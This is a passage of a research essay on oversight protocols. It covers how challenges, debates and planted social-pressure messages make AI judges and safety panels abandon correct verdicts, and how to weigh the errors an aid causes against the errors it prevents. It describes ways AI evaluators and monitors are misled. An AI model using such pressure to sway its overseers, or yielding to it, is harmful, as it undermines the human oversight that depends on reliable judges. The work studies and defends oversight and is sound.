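When every challenge opposed the verdict, the judges abandoned 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling which to abandon. Because 68% of the original verdicts were correct, most of the abandoned verdicts (64%) were correct too.

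In the balanced version, about half of the challenges favored the answer the judge had already picked, so reversals should have fallen by about half. They fell by slightly more. Under the most damaging type of challenge, the loss of agreement with people shrank to a sixth of its previous size. Doubts and reasons caused no loss.

In the balanced results, the judges picked the favored answer 49.4% of the time after a challenge, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. Since 19.4% of verdicts reversed, the judges must have abandoned their choice about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it. They seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the challenge argued for.

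The effect of letting people argue with an AI judge depends on the challenger. An opponent who sees every verdict and always disputes it might cause a loss of 19.8 points. The 3.3-point loss applies to a challenger whose preference is unrelated to the judge's. A challenger who was usually right might have improved the verdicts, but the experiment didn't include one.

The judges' stated confidence gave no warning, since they rated every verdict between 70 and 100. Disagreement was more informative. Where the two models had first picked different answers, 75% of verdicts reversed under the always-opposing challenges, compared with 43% where they had agreed. (They had disagreed on only 17 pairs.)

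### When AI judges discuss a verdict

If disagreement shows which verdicts are fragile, it is worth preserving, but discussion tends to eliminate it. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a usable answer in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion.

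Three rounds of discussion corrected two of the majority's 24 mistakes and spoiled none of its 267 correct verdicts. By the ordinary count, the discussion did no harm and helped slightly, but it also removed the disagreement that could have flagged the remaining mistakes. Only 8 of the 24 mistakes were unanimous at the start, while all 22 remaining mistakes were unanimous at the end. A company that sent split votes to a human reviewer would have caught two-thirds of the mistakes before the discussion and none after it.

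Most of the new agreement would have appeared without persuasion or conformity, even though nearly all the individual changes (96.3%) went toward the majority and so looked like one or the other. When Shu asked the models to look again carefully without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose 80% as much. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with groups of five GPT-4o agents answering questions on which they had disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer after reflecting alone. Dutta and Moharir's judges didn't change a single verdict when asked neutrally to look again, so the baseline rate of changes in one experiment can't be assumed to apply to another.

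Discussion can also turn a panel's correct verdicts into wrong ones. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) gives the full two-by-two table of right and wrong answers before and after discussion for a panel built from one model, GLM-4.6. Discussion made 6 of the panel's 152 correct majority answers wrong (3.9%) and corrected 5 of its 48 wrong ones (10.4%), so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

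Other panels did worse. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. Discussion lowered accuracy in every setup, even though the models could see the reference answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), more agents switched from right to wrong answers than from wrong to right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared panels with single models at checking whether a text was supported by its sources. When their labels differed, the panel was right 54%, 50% and 30% of the time on three datasets. Hao and colleagues found more favorable results, with corrections outnumbering harmful changes when at least one other agent had the right answer.

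The makeup of the panel may explain part of this variation. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either a true or a false belief about a topic in their instructions, showed them a debate, and then had them discuss it. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion:

| Panel | Minority judge was right and gave in | Minority judge was wrong and corrected itself |
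|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, a minority judge was more likely to give up a wrong answer, and this reversal was statistically significant with seven judges. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

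Voting without discussion avoids some of these losses, but it fails if every judge has read the same misleading message. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six small open-weight models label content as safe or unsafe, then asked again after adding a message in which six imaginary reviewers gave the wrong label. In the control message, the reviewers abstained.

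| Harmless items labeled unsafe | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After reviewers abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After reviewers gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting corrects a mistaken judge only when most of the others are right. Once the message had pushed the average judge's error rate to 87.5%, voting overrode the few correct verdicts that were left. The message again pushed judges mostly toward rejecting items. When a message contradicted their verdict, judges followed it about 75% of the time if it called the item unsafe and 17% of the time if it called the item safe, so the panel missed hardly any more harmful items than before.

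### What may carry over to people

The same arithmetic applies to human evaluators, because it doesn't depend on who is judging. A test in which every message opposes the evaluator will exaggerate the losses from a good aid. A warning that makes people distrust an aid will also make them miss some of its corrections.

People probably also defer after checking, as some did in the older automation experiments. But they skip checks partly because checking is tedious, so stopping early may explain a larger share of their harmful flips than of the Claude judges'.

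The effect of attributing a claim to an expert is less certain. When Sonnet had to list the errors in failed attempts, a claim attributed to an expert had about twice the effect of the same claim attributed to another AI judge. But with physicians, the supposed source of wrong advice made little difference.

Confidence also seems to work differently in people and AI models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, so an overseer could use confidence to decide which judgments to recheck. But AI models can be very sure of an answer they have just been talked into. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that had made a harmful flip gave their new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92.

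Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges the kind of debate that had raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% accuracy, which could be chance, and GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Claude had about twice as many correct verdicts to lose as people did, so its drop doesn't show that people are harder to mislead. A judge that started at 85% and had the same flip rates as the people in that experiment would have lost nearly 4 points.

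People may also need a higher noise floor than AI judges. Feng and colleagues asked for the same comparison twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. When the answers were of similar quality, the verdicts of 20 graduate students conflicted 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models. Different students judged each order, so the 33% includes ordinary disagreement between people. That disagreement also offers protection, because people will react differently to the same misleading note, while copies of one AI judge are likely to all be misled by it.

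## Should an error the aid caused count for more than one it failed to prevent?

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 cases and gets 900 right without help. With an inert aid, which the evaluator ignores, the same 100 errors remain. A persuasive aid leads the evaluator to correct 40 of those errors but also to abandon 40 correct judgments, which again leaves 100 errors. Accuracy is 90% with either aid. Anyone who still prefers the inert aid must think that an error the aid caused counts for more than one it failed to prevent.

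*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the same puzzle in medicine. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four patients in five survive with either drug, but the second kills a fifth of the half who would have recovered untreated, or 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favor the first drug, a preference that survival rates can't explain.

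They also prove that the gain from any action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The net-gain equation is a simple case of this, with a right judgment worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0. To favor the safer option, they give harm a larger weight, *w*:

score = helpful flips − *w* × harmful flips

When *w* is 1, the two aids tie at zero. When *w* is 2, the persuasive aid scores −40.

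Giving caused errors extra weight adds no errors when it only decides between equally accurate options, so the harder cases are aids that raise accuracy. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases an aid corrects 60 of 100 errors and causes 40 new ones, leaving 80. With *w* at 2, the aid scores 60 − (2 × 40) = −20, and a company that followed the score would reject it and accept 20 more errors per 1,000 cases.

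### The case for extra weight

The most familiar argument for giving more weight to errors the aid caused is about responsibility. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, read "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient who would have lived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists (who judge acts by their results) think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree.

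Anyone who gives extra weight to errors an aid causes must also explain why the corrections it causes don't earn extra credit, since that credit would make the two aids equal again. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, mention one possible answer from Mogensen and MacAskill, that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm.

Even if that is right, the comparison with medicine is shaky. A doctor didn't cause the patient's disease, but a company that runs an oversight protocol chose its evaluators and is responsible for their unaided errors too. If it withholds an aid that it knows would correct 40 of those errors, it can hardly claim that it merely let them happen.

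A second argument for giving caused errors more weight is that they fall on different people from the errors the aid prevents. The persuasive aid spares 40 people a wrong judgment and exposes 40 others to one. Those others can complain that they would have been fine without the aid. But if the company withdrew it, the 40 people it had spared could make the same complaint about the withdrawal. Before anyone knows who will be affected, everyone faces a 10% chance of a wrong judgment with either aid.

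The complaint is more serious if the new errors fall on one group of people. Separate error rates for each group will usually, but not always, reveal this. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, cite an example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe for women and harms some men.

The remaining arguments are about what happens after the evaluator judges a case. One is that an aid can deprive the company of an independent check. Suppose the persuasive aid is an AI's verdict, which is also right on 900 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's. The company sends every case where the evaluator and the AI disagree to an expert who is always right.

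| | Inert aid | Persuasive aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where evaluator and AI disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Evaluator errors among them | 90 | 50 |
| Errors left after the expert's review | 10 | 50 |

The expert catches 50 of the 60 old errors that the persuasive aid failed to fix. The 40 errors the aid caused all go uncaught, because the evaluator and the AI now agree on them. Here an error the aid caused is worse than one it didn't prevent, though the company also pays for 80 fewer expert reviews.

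The other argument is that the aid may share blind spots with the AI it helps check, especially if both come from the same model. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pieces of work have flaws, and the evaluator alone misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms. An aid with the same blind spots might clear up 40 false alarms and persuade the evaluator to accept 40 more flawed pieces. The total is still 100 errors, but missed flaws have tripled from 20 to 60. The 40 added flaws may also have something in common, so a model that learns from the evaluator's approvals could learn to produce more of them.

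Both are good reasons to distrust a tie in accuracy, but neither requires giving caused errors extra weight. The company can count the errors left at the end of the whole protocol (10 and 50 in the first example). It can also count missed flaws and false alarms separately. If it does this and also doubles the weight of caused errors, it counts the same damage twice.

Responsibility and fairness are moral reasons to give extra weight to errors the aid caused, and they would apply even if both kinds of error had the same later consequences. Lost independence and shared blind spots are predicted consequences that a company can test for. Until a company measures them, the extra weight can serve as a rough substitute for them. After that, the company needs a moral argument to keep the extra weight.

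### What extra weight does to decisions

The main objection to any extra weight is that it favors whatever is already in place. Suppose the company has used the persuasive aid for years and considers removing it. Removal would bring back the 40 errors that the aid corrects and eliminate the 40 that it causes. With *w* at 2, removing the aid scores −40, the same as adding it, so the company should keep the aid if it already uses it but otherwise shouldn't adopt it.

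Always comparing with the unaided judgment removes this contradiction, but someone has to choose that baseline. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), harm depends instead on a default level of well-being. If the default were a correct judgment, withholding an aid that would have corrected an error could count as harm.

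Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that giving extra weight to the harm a choice causes can favor the more dangerous option. A player has to fire one of two guns, one with a 1/6 chance of killing the player and the other with a 1/7 chance. Because the two guns are independent, switching to the safer one has a 6/42 chance of saving a player the other gun would have killed, and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have lived. If deaths caused by the switch count double, the losses (10/42) outweigh the gains (6/42), and the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

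Gelman and Mikhaeil think the answer could differ, even with the same numbers, if particular people were at risk. They imagine one snakebite antidote that fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another that fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. Switching from the first to the second would kill people with the second condition whom the first would have saved. With the guns, there is no such group, and luck alone determines who dies. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging over the luck before applying the weight. Under that method, the safer gun counts as improving everyone's chances and harming nobody.

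For AI judges too, any extra weight should apply only to a fall in the judge's probability of being right on an item, because some verdicts change randomly from one run to the next. Giving double weight to random changes from right to wrong would make an aid that did nothing look harmful.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight by applying the same arithmetic to bail decisions. Suppose 6/7 of arrested people would avoid rearrest before trial if the judge set cash bail, and 5/6 would if the judge released them without it. Bail then prevents slightly more rearrests than it causes. But because bail is coercive, a judge might reasonably care more about the rearrests it causes than about those it prevents. Koch and colleagues conclude that whether the extra weight is sensible depends on the setting.

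Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that these preferences break the standard axioms of rational choice. Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences satisfy those axioms as long as the decision-maker ranks complete situations, including what would have happened under the other option. Someone can therefore double the weight on caused errors without contradicting themselves, though the proof doesn't show that they should. Koch and colleagues add that averaging over luck first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, removes the asymmetry under mild conditions.

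Comparing options two at a time can still cause trouble. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three ways to treat tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects, 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant disease |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects, 5/6 get a less resistant form |

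Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. Weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones, but they harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. The ranking is circular because it counts how many people are better or worse off and ignores by how much. Sawant and Stensrud note that this doesn't happen when outcomes are simply good or bad. Judgments that are right or wrong therefore avoid the problem if flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right count equally. If the weights are unequal, comparing every aid with the same unaided judgment also prevents circular rankings, because each aid gets a single score. A company that grades evaluators from 0 to 100 would need to consider the size of each change.

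Sometimes a large reduction in harm requires only a small loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues studied a statistical model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%. If an aid has a similar setting, such as a confidence threshold for giving advice, an overseer might be able to avoid most of the harmful flips with a small loss in accuracy, though the trade-off could be less favorable than in the drug model.

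### Counting harm that nobody can observe

In this literature, an action causes counterfactual harm to someone if they would have been better off without it. An aid causes this kind of harm when it produces a harmful flip. The usual measure is the share of all cases with such a flip, not the harmful flip rate.

Richens and colleagues compare what happened after the action with what would have happened without it. For an oversight aid, they would watch evaluators use it and ask which of their wrong judgments would have been right without it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) instead watch people judge alone and ask which of their right judgments the aid would have made wrong. Averaged over the same people and cases, both approaches give the same number. Straitouri and colleagues prefer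 theirs because it can estimate the harm before anyone has used the aid.

Either way, half of the comparison is missing, and separate groups give only upper and lower limits on the rate of harmful flips. Suppose one group is right 90% of the time without an aid and another is right 92% of the time with it. Harmful flips could then make up from 0% to 8% of cases. With *w* at 2, the aid's score per 1,000 cases is between +20 and −60. A company that plans for the worst case would reject the aid even if the aid had never misled anyone.

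Ben-Michael and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for rules to decide which hospital patients should have right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The best rule depended heavily on how much weight they gave to harm and which policy they compared it against. Under rules that limited the share of patients the procedure might kill, a larger share might die for lack of it.

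Koch and Imai show that data from separate groups are enough only when the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under one option. Extra weight on harmful flips doesn't qualify, because a harmful flip depends on two outcomes (right without the aid and wrong with it). When there are only two options, any additive loss leads to the same choices as an ordinary loss that ignores what would have happened under the other option. So in a choice between using an aid and not using it, the extra weight makes a difference only when separate groups can't fully measure the loss.

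An added assumption can fill the gap. If we assume that an aid can correct wrong judgments but never overturn right ones, the rise in accuracy equals the share of judgments it corrected. But this assumption rules out the harm in question. Straitouri and colleagues use weaker assumptions that suit one particular kind of aid.

### Capping the harm

The aid is a shortlist of labels from which a person must choose the one that describes a picture. An AI classifier scores 16 possible labels, and the shortlist keeps the top label plus any other that scores at least 1 − λ. When λ is 0, the list has one label, so the AI in effect decides, and when λ is 1, the list has all 16, so the person works alone.

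A shortlist can do harm by leaving out the right label, since someone who would have chosen it no longer can. Could it also do harm when the right label is still there? Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about that:

- Counterfactual monotonicity means that removing wrong labels never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the person was right alone and the list leaves out the right label. Anyone with a set of unaided answers can count those cases. Nobody can verify the assumption, because it compares two answers that the same person would have given under identical conditions.
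- Interventional monotonicity means only that, for a given picture, a shorter list that still has the right label doesn't lower people's chance of success. An experiment can test this, but the assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower limit is the count above. The upper limit adds every case where the person was wrong alone and the right label is on the list.

That upper limit is very loose. If λ is 1, the list changes nothing, so the harm is zero, but the upper limit equals the person's unaided error rate. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two limits is often large.

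Under the stronger assumption, capping the harm takes three steps. The overseer first collects *n* cases with known answers and people's unaided judgments. For each value of λ, the overseer then counts the cases, *k*, where the person was right and the list would have left out the right label. Each of these has a loss of 1, and every other case has a loss of 0. Finally, the overseer finds the smallest λ that satisfies

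(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the maximum acceptable harm. That λ and every higher one are allowed, because longer lists leave out fewer right answers. The overseer can then choose the most accurate of them.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as harmful. With a 1% limit and 999 cases, the aid can spoil at most nine judgments. With fewer than 99 cases, it can't meet the limit even if it spoils none.

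The method guarantees that the expected harm on a new case is at most α, averaged over the new case and the random choice of the *n* cases. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose expected harm is above α. The guarantee is also an average across people, so one group could suffer much more harm than another.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 photographs that earlier researchers had distorted to make them harder to recognize. The data included 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people. On the hardest pictures they used, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the five classifiers were right between 69.1% and 84.6% of the time. Every shortlist that left anything out caused some harm. The method usually kept the harm below the limit and sometimes rejected thresholds that would have been safe. When the limit was 1%, the most accurate threshold exceeded it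 with all five classifiers.

In that test, a statistical model predicted how accurate people would be with the lists. A second dataset, with 194,407 real answers from 2,751 people who used the lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm. However, the harm figures in both tests depend on the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity. They include only the right answers that the lists ruled out, so they would leave out anyone whom a shorter list had confused.

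Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of picture, treated every wrong answer as equally bad, and assumed that the reference labels were correct and that future cases would resemble past ones.

A bigger limit for oversight is that critiques and debates do harm by persuading evaluators rather than by forbidding answers, and nobody can calculate that harm from unaided judgments alone.

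The method does fit confidence-based routing. When the only labels are "accurate" and "inaccurate", a list with one label means the AI decides, and a list with both means a person judges alone. The DeepMind rule, which sent sentences to people when the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, works like a shortlist with λ at 0.62. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it kept. A 1% limit on the full set of 1,918 would allow 19 harmful cases, so the rule would exceed the limit if people could have judged more than about 15% of those 125 correctly. Neither assumption about shortlists is needed here, because people see no list that could influence them.

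An aid can meet a limit on harm alone by doing nothing. To prevent this, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) set a second limit in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*. A person first lists the plausible answers, then an AI removes some and adds others. The two limits cap how often the AI drops a right answer the person had listed and how often it fails to add one the person had missed. These rates are closely related to the two flip rates, and each has its own denominator, so nobody has to agree on a single weight. The result is still a list, though, and someone has to choose an answer from it.

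*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the two limits to longer exchanges, where the AI's early suggestions can affect what the person proposes later. In that version, users define what counts as harm.

### When only the bad flips get noticed

People who deploy AI may also weigh caused errors more heavily out of self-interest, because they get blamed for them. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give the example of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi service in San Francisco. A 2023 report found that its taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ones. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would not have done that. California withdrew the company's license,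 and GM gave up on self-driving taxis about a year later.

Lehner and Yeo analyze decisions like this with a counterfactual outcomes matrix, which splits the usual table of right and wrong decisions by what the person would have decided alone. Their main example is a radiologist who uses AI to look for cancer. They made up the numbers, which look like this for 1,000 patients:

| | Right either way | Harmful flip | Helpful flip | Wrong either way |
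|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 135 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| No cancer | 550 | 70 | 90 | 90 |

Accuracy rises from 76.5% to 80%. Lehner and Yeo then score each outcome by its value to the hospital, with a missed cancer lowest, at −10. The average score per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40. Neither figure so far depends on who or what caused each error.

Next, they add a bonus or penalty for each flip, which counts only if someone finds out that the AI was responsible:

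| Effect of the AI | Patients | Bonus or penalty | Chance of discovery | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist misses a cancer | 10 | −30 | 80% | −0.240 |
| Radiologist finds an extra cancer | 25 | +5 | 1% | +0.001 |
| Radiologist raises a false alarm | 70 | −2 | 10% | −0.014 |
| Radiologist avoids a false alarm | 90 | +5 | 1% | +0.005 |

The average score falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 without AI. The AI leaves patients better off but the hospital worse off, almost entirely because of ten missed cancers.

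The penalty of −30 is only part of the reason. Hospitals investigate missed cancers but have little reason to investigate correct diagnoses, so they rarely learn when the AI has helped. If they discovered all four kinds of flip 80% of the time, the bonuses and penalties would add 0.11 to the score instead of subtracting 0.25, even with the same −30 penalty. An overseer who looks into flips only after something has gone wrong will have the same distorted view. Checking a random sample of all judgments would correct it.

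Lehner and Yeo also simulated different ways of using the AI. When the radiologist accepted its confident findings of cancer but ignored its all-clears, the penalties almost disappeared, and both patients and the hospital did better than without AI. Letting the radiologist read the AI's explanations in the remaining cases improved the diagnoses further but brought the penalties back, because the explanations sometimes persuaded the radiologist to accept a wrong answer.

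## How should unequal error costs decide which protocol to use?

An accuracy score counts a missed flaw and a false alarm equally, though they are seldom equally bad. If an evaluator rejects sound code, the developer may waste an hour looking for a bug that isn't there. Approving code with a security hole can do far more damage.

Suppose a company has evaluators check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are flawed. It can give them no aid, a verdict with reasoning (aid A), or evidence only (aid B). All the numbers are invented:

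| | No aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, out of 100 | 70 | 70 − 20 + 10 = 60 | 70 − 5 + 10 = 75 |
| Sound outputs accepted, out of 900 | 810 | 810 − 10 + 60 = 860 | 810 − 15 + 30 = 825 |
| Missed flaws | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 90 | 40 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 92% | 90% |

Aid A has the highest accuracy, but accuracy is a questionable guide here because the company could accept all 1,000 outputs without review and be right 90% of the time.

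Let *k* be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed flaw. The total costs, measured in false alarms, are:

- No aid: 30*k* + 90
- Aid A: 40*k* + 40
- Aid B: 25*k* + 75

Aid B is better than aid A once *k* exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3. Aid A is worse than no aid once *k* exceeds 5. Aid B is better than no aid whatever *k* is, because it leads to fewer errors of both kinds.

The final counts of missed flaws and false alarms determine this choice. Aid A would lead to the same number of missed flaws if evaluators had lost 10 catches and gained none, instead of losing 20 and gaining 10. A company that only wants to choose among these three options for similar work doesn't need to count flips unless it gives extra weight to errors the aid caused.

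### Net benefit and signal detection

Medical researchers have a standard method for this problem, called decision curve analysis. It starts from a single evaluator's choice. If an output has probability *p* of being flawed, accepting it has an expected cost of *pk* and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal at

*p* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

and the evaluator should reject anything above that threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

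The method then scores each option by its net benefit, which in the terms used here is

net benefit = (flaws caught − false alarms / *k*) / number of outputs

When *k* is 5, the net benefit is 0.052 with no aid, 0.052 with aid A and 0.060 with aid B. A net benefit of 0.060 is as good as catching 60 flaws per 1,000 outputs with no false alarms. Net benefit always ranks the options in the same order as total cost does.

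Decision curve analysis also compares every option with accepting everything and rejecting everything. In this example, using unaided evaluators is better than accepting everything only when *k* is above 9/7. Aid B is better than accepting everything when *k* is above 1, and better than rejecting everything when *k* is below 33.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) considers whether doctors should adopt a new test that correctly clears more healthy people but detects fewer sick ones. Doctors can't decide this from measures of accuracy, because the choice depends on how bad each error is. Aid A involves the same kind of tradeoff.

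Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, explains where the trade comes from. It separates how well evaluators can tell flawed work from sound work (their sensitivity, written *d*′) from how readily they reject (their criterion). If *H* is the share of flaws they catch and *F* the share of sound outputs they reject, then

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The theory can also show what *k* would make the evaluators' criterion the best one. With nine sound outputs for every flawed one, that is

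implied *k* = 9 / exp(½[z(*F*)² − z(*H*)²])

| | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1.81 | 4.5 |
| Aid A | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| Aid B | 2.06 | 4.3 |

Aid A makes evaluators slightly better at telling good work from bad, but it also makes them much more lenient. They behave as if a missed flaw were half as bad as they used to think. Aid B improves their ability to tell good work from bad more than Aid A does, and it hardly changes how lenient they are.

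Leniency alone could produce aid A's accuracy. According to the same model, unaided evaluators would be right 92% of the time if they rejected only the most obviously flawed outputs, and they would then catch about 38 flaws instead of 70. (The model assumes that the evaluators' impressions of flawed and sound work follow two normal curves with equal spread, which real data may not fit.)

Guo and colleagues draw a related distinction between following an AI too often and following it in the wrong cases. Their method accepts any scoring rule, so it too can count a missed flaw as *k* false alarms.

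An AI judge that is told *k* may not apply the threshold correctly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that base language models fail at decisions of this kind, even with only two actions and two error costs. A company that gives an AI judge a value of *k* should check that its verdicts change at the right probability.

### What the flip counts add

Flip counts help when the company wants to improve a protocol rather than choose one. Evaluators catch 60 flaws with aid A and 75 with aid B, but these totals don't show whether A fails to help evaluators or misleads them. The flip counts show that each aid led evaluators to 10 new catches, so the whole difference comes from the catches they lost, 20 with A and 5 with B. The main problem with aid A is therefore that it reassures evaluators about flaws they have already found, and making it better at finding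 flaws would not fix that.

We can also use the flips to forecast the effect of changing the aid. Suppose every loss followed a wrong verdict, and a better version of aid A gives half as many wrong verdicts on outputs that evaluators first judged correctly. If evaluators respond to verdicts as before, they will lose 10 catches and 5 correct acceptances. Even with no new gains, the cost falls to 30*k* + 35, and aid B is better only when *k* exceeds 8.

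If aid A gave twice as many wrong verdicts, evaluators would lose 40 catches and 20 correct acceptances. With the same gains as before, accuracy would be 89%, still above the unaided 88%. But the cost would be 60*k* + 50, which is higher than the unaided cost when *k* exceeds 4/3. A company that tracked only accuracy would still conclude that the aid helped.

The third use is deciding what to check again. With aid A, evaluators change their verdict from reject to accept on 80 outputs. Sixty of these are sound outputs they had wrongly rejected, and the other 20 are the lost catches, so a quarter are flawed. Of the 820 outputs that evaluators accepted both times, 20 (2.4%) are flawed. A random sample of 80 from all 900 outputs accepted with the aid would contain three or four flawed ones on average, compared with 20 among the 80 with changed verdicts.

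Suppose a second reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 80, catches 16 of the 20 flaws, and wrongly rejects 15 of the 60 sound outputs. If a false alarm costs as much as 20 minutes of work, the reviewer's time costs 12 false alarms. The company has three options for the 80 outputs:

| What to do with the 80 outputs | Cost |
|---|---|
| Leave them accepted | 20*k* |
| Send them to the reviewer | 4*k* + 27 |
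| Restore the original rejections | 60 |

Review costs least when *k* is between about 1.7 and 8.25. Below that range, catching the flaws isn't worth the reviewer's time. Above it, the company should simply restore the rejections, letting the aid turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* derives the same pattern for medicine. Another test is worth running only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, which depend on the test's accuracy and cost. With this reviewer and a *k* of 5, the thresholds are about 9% and 34%. The 80 changed verdicts fall inside that range because 25% of those outputs are flawed, while the 820 unchanged acceptances fall well below it. Another 20 verdicts move from accept to reject. Half of those outputs are flawed, which puts them above the range, so they should stay rejected.

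All of this requires evaluators to record a verdict before they see the aid. The reviewer also has to resist the reasoning that persuaded the first evaluator, so it would be sensible to show the reviewer the original objection but not the aid's argument.

### Evaluator time

Aids change how long people spend on each case as well as what they decide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both. About 2,000 people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Sometimes they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and sometimes the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left people the rest. The last column below converts average seconds per statement into hours:

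| Protocol | Accuracy | Human hours per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| People without an aid | 68.9% | 13.4 |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 12.4 |
| Routing, people without an aid | 74.7% | 4.5 |
| Routing, people who see the AI's estimate | 74.9% | 5.6 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |

Routing was more accurate than having people judge everything, and it took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they still judged raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and added about an hour of work. Compared with the AI alone, routing without an aid got about 14 more statements right per 1,000 and took roughly 19 minutes of human time for each additional correct statement. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and this experiment counted both kinds equally.

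Agarwal and colleagues also forecast the results with a better AI. They had measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate, so they could replace GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without running a new experiment. With web search, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. People who saw its estimate on every statement would be right 83.0% of the time. The best routing rule would send people 13.9% of the statements and raise overall accuracy to 86.7%. The forecast assumes that people respond to a given estimate in the same way whichever model it comes from.

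Their best rule for GPT-4o left people the statements with an estimate between 33% and 69%. With unequal costs, a routing rule should be lopsided. In the invented example, unaided evaluators miss 30% of flaws and reject 10% of sound outputs. If the AI puts the probability of a flaw at *x*, accepting the output costs *xk*, rejecting it costs 1 − *x*, and sending it to an evaluator costs 0.3*xk* + 0.1(1 − *x*), ignoring time. Choosing the cheapest option gives these limits:

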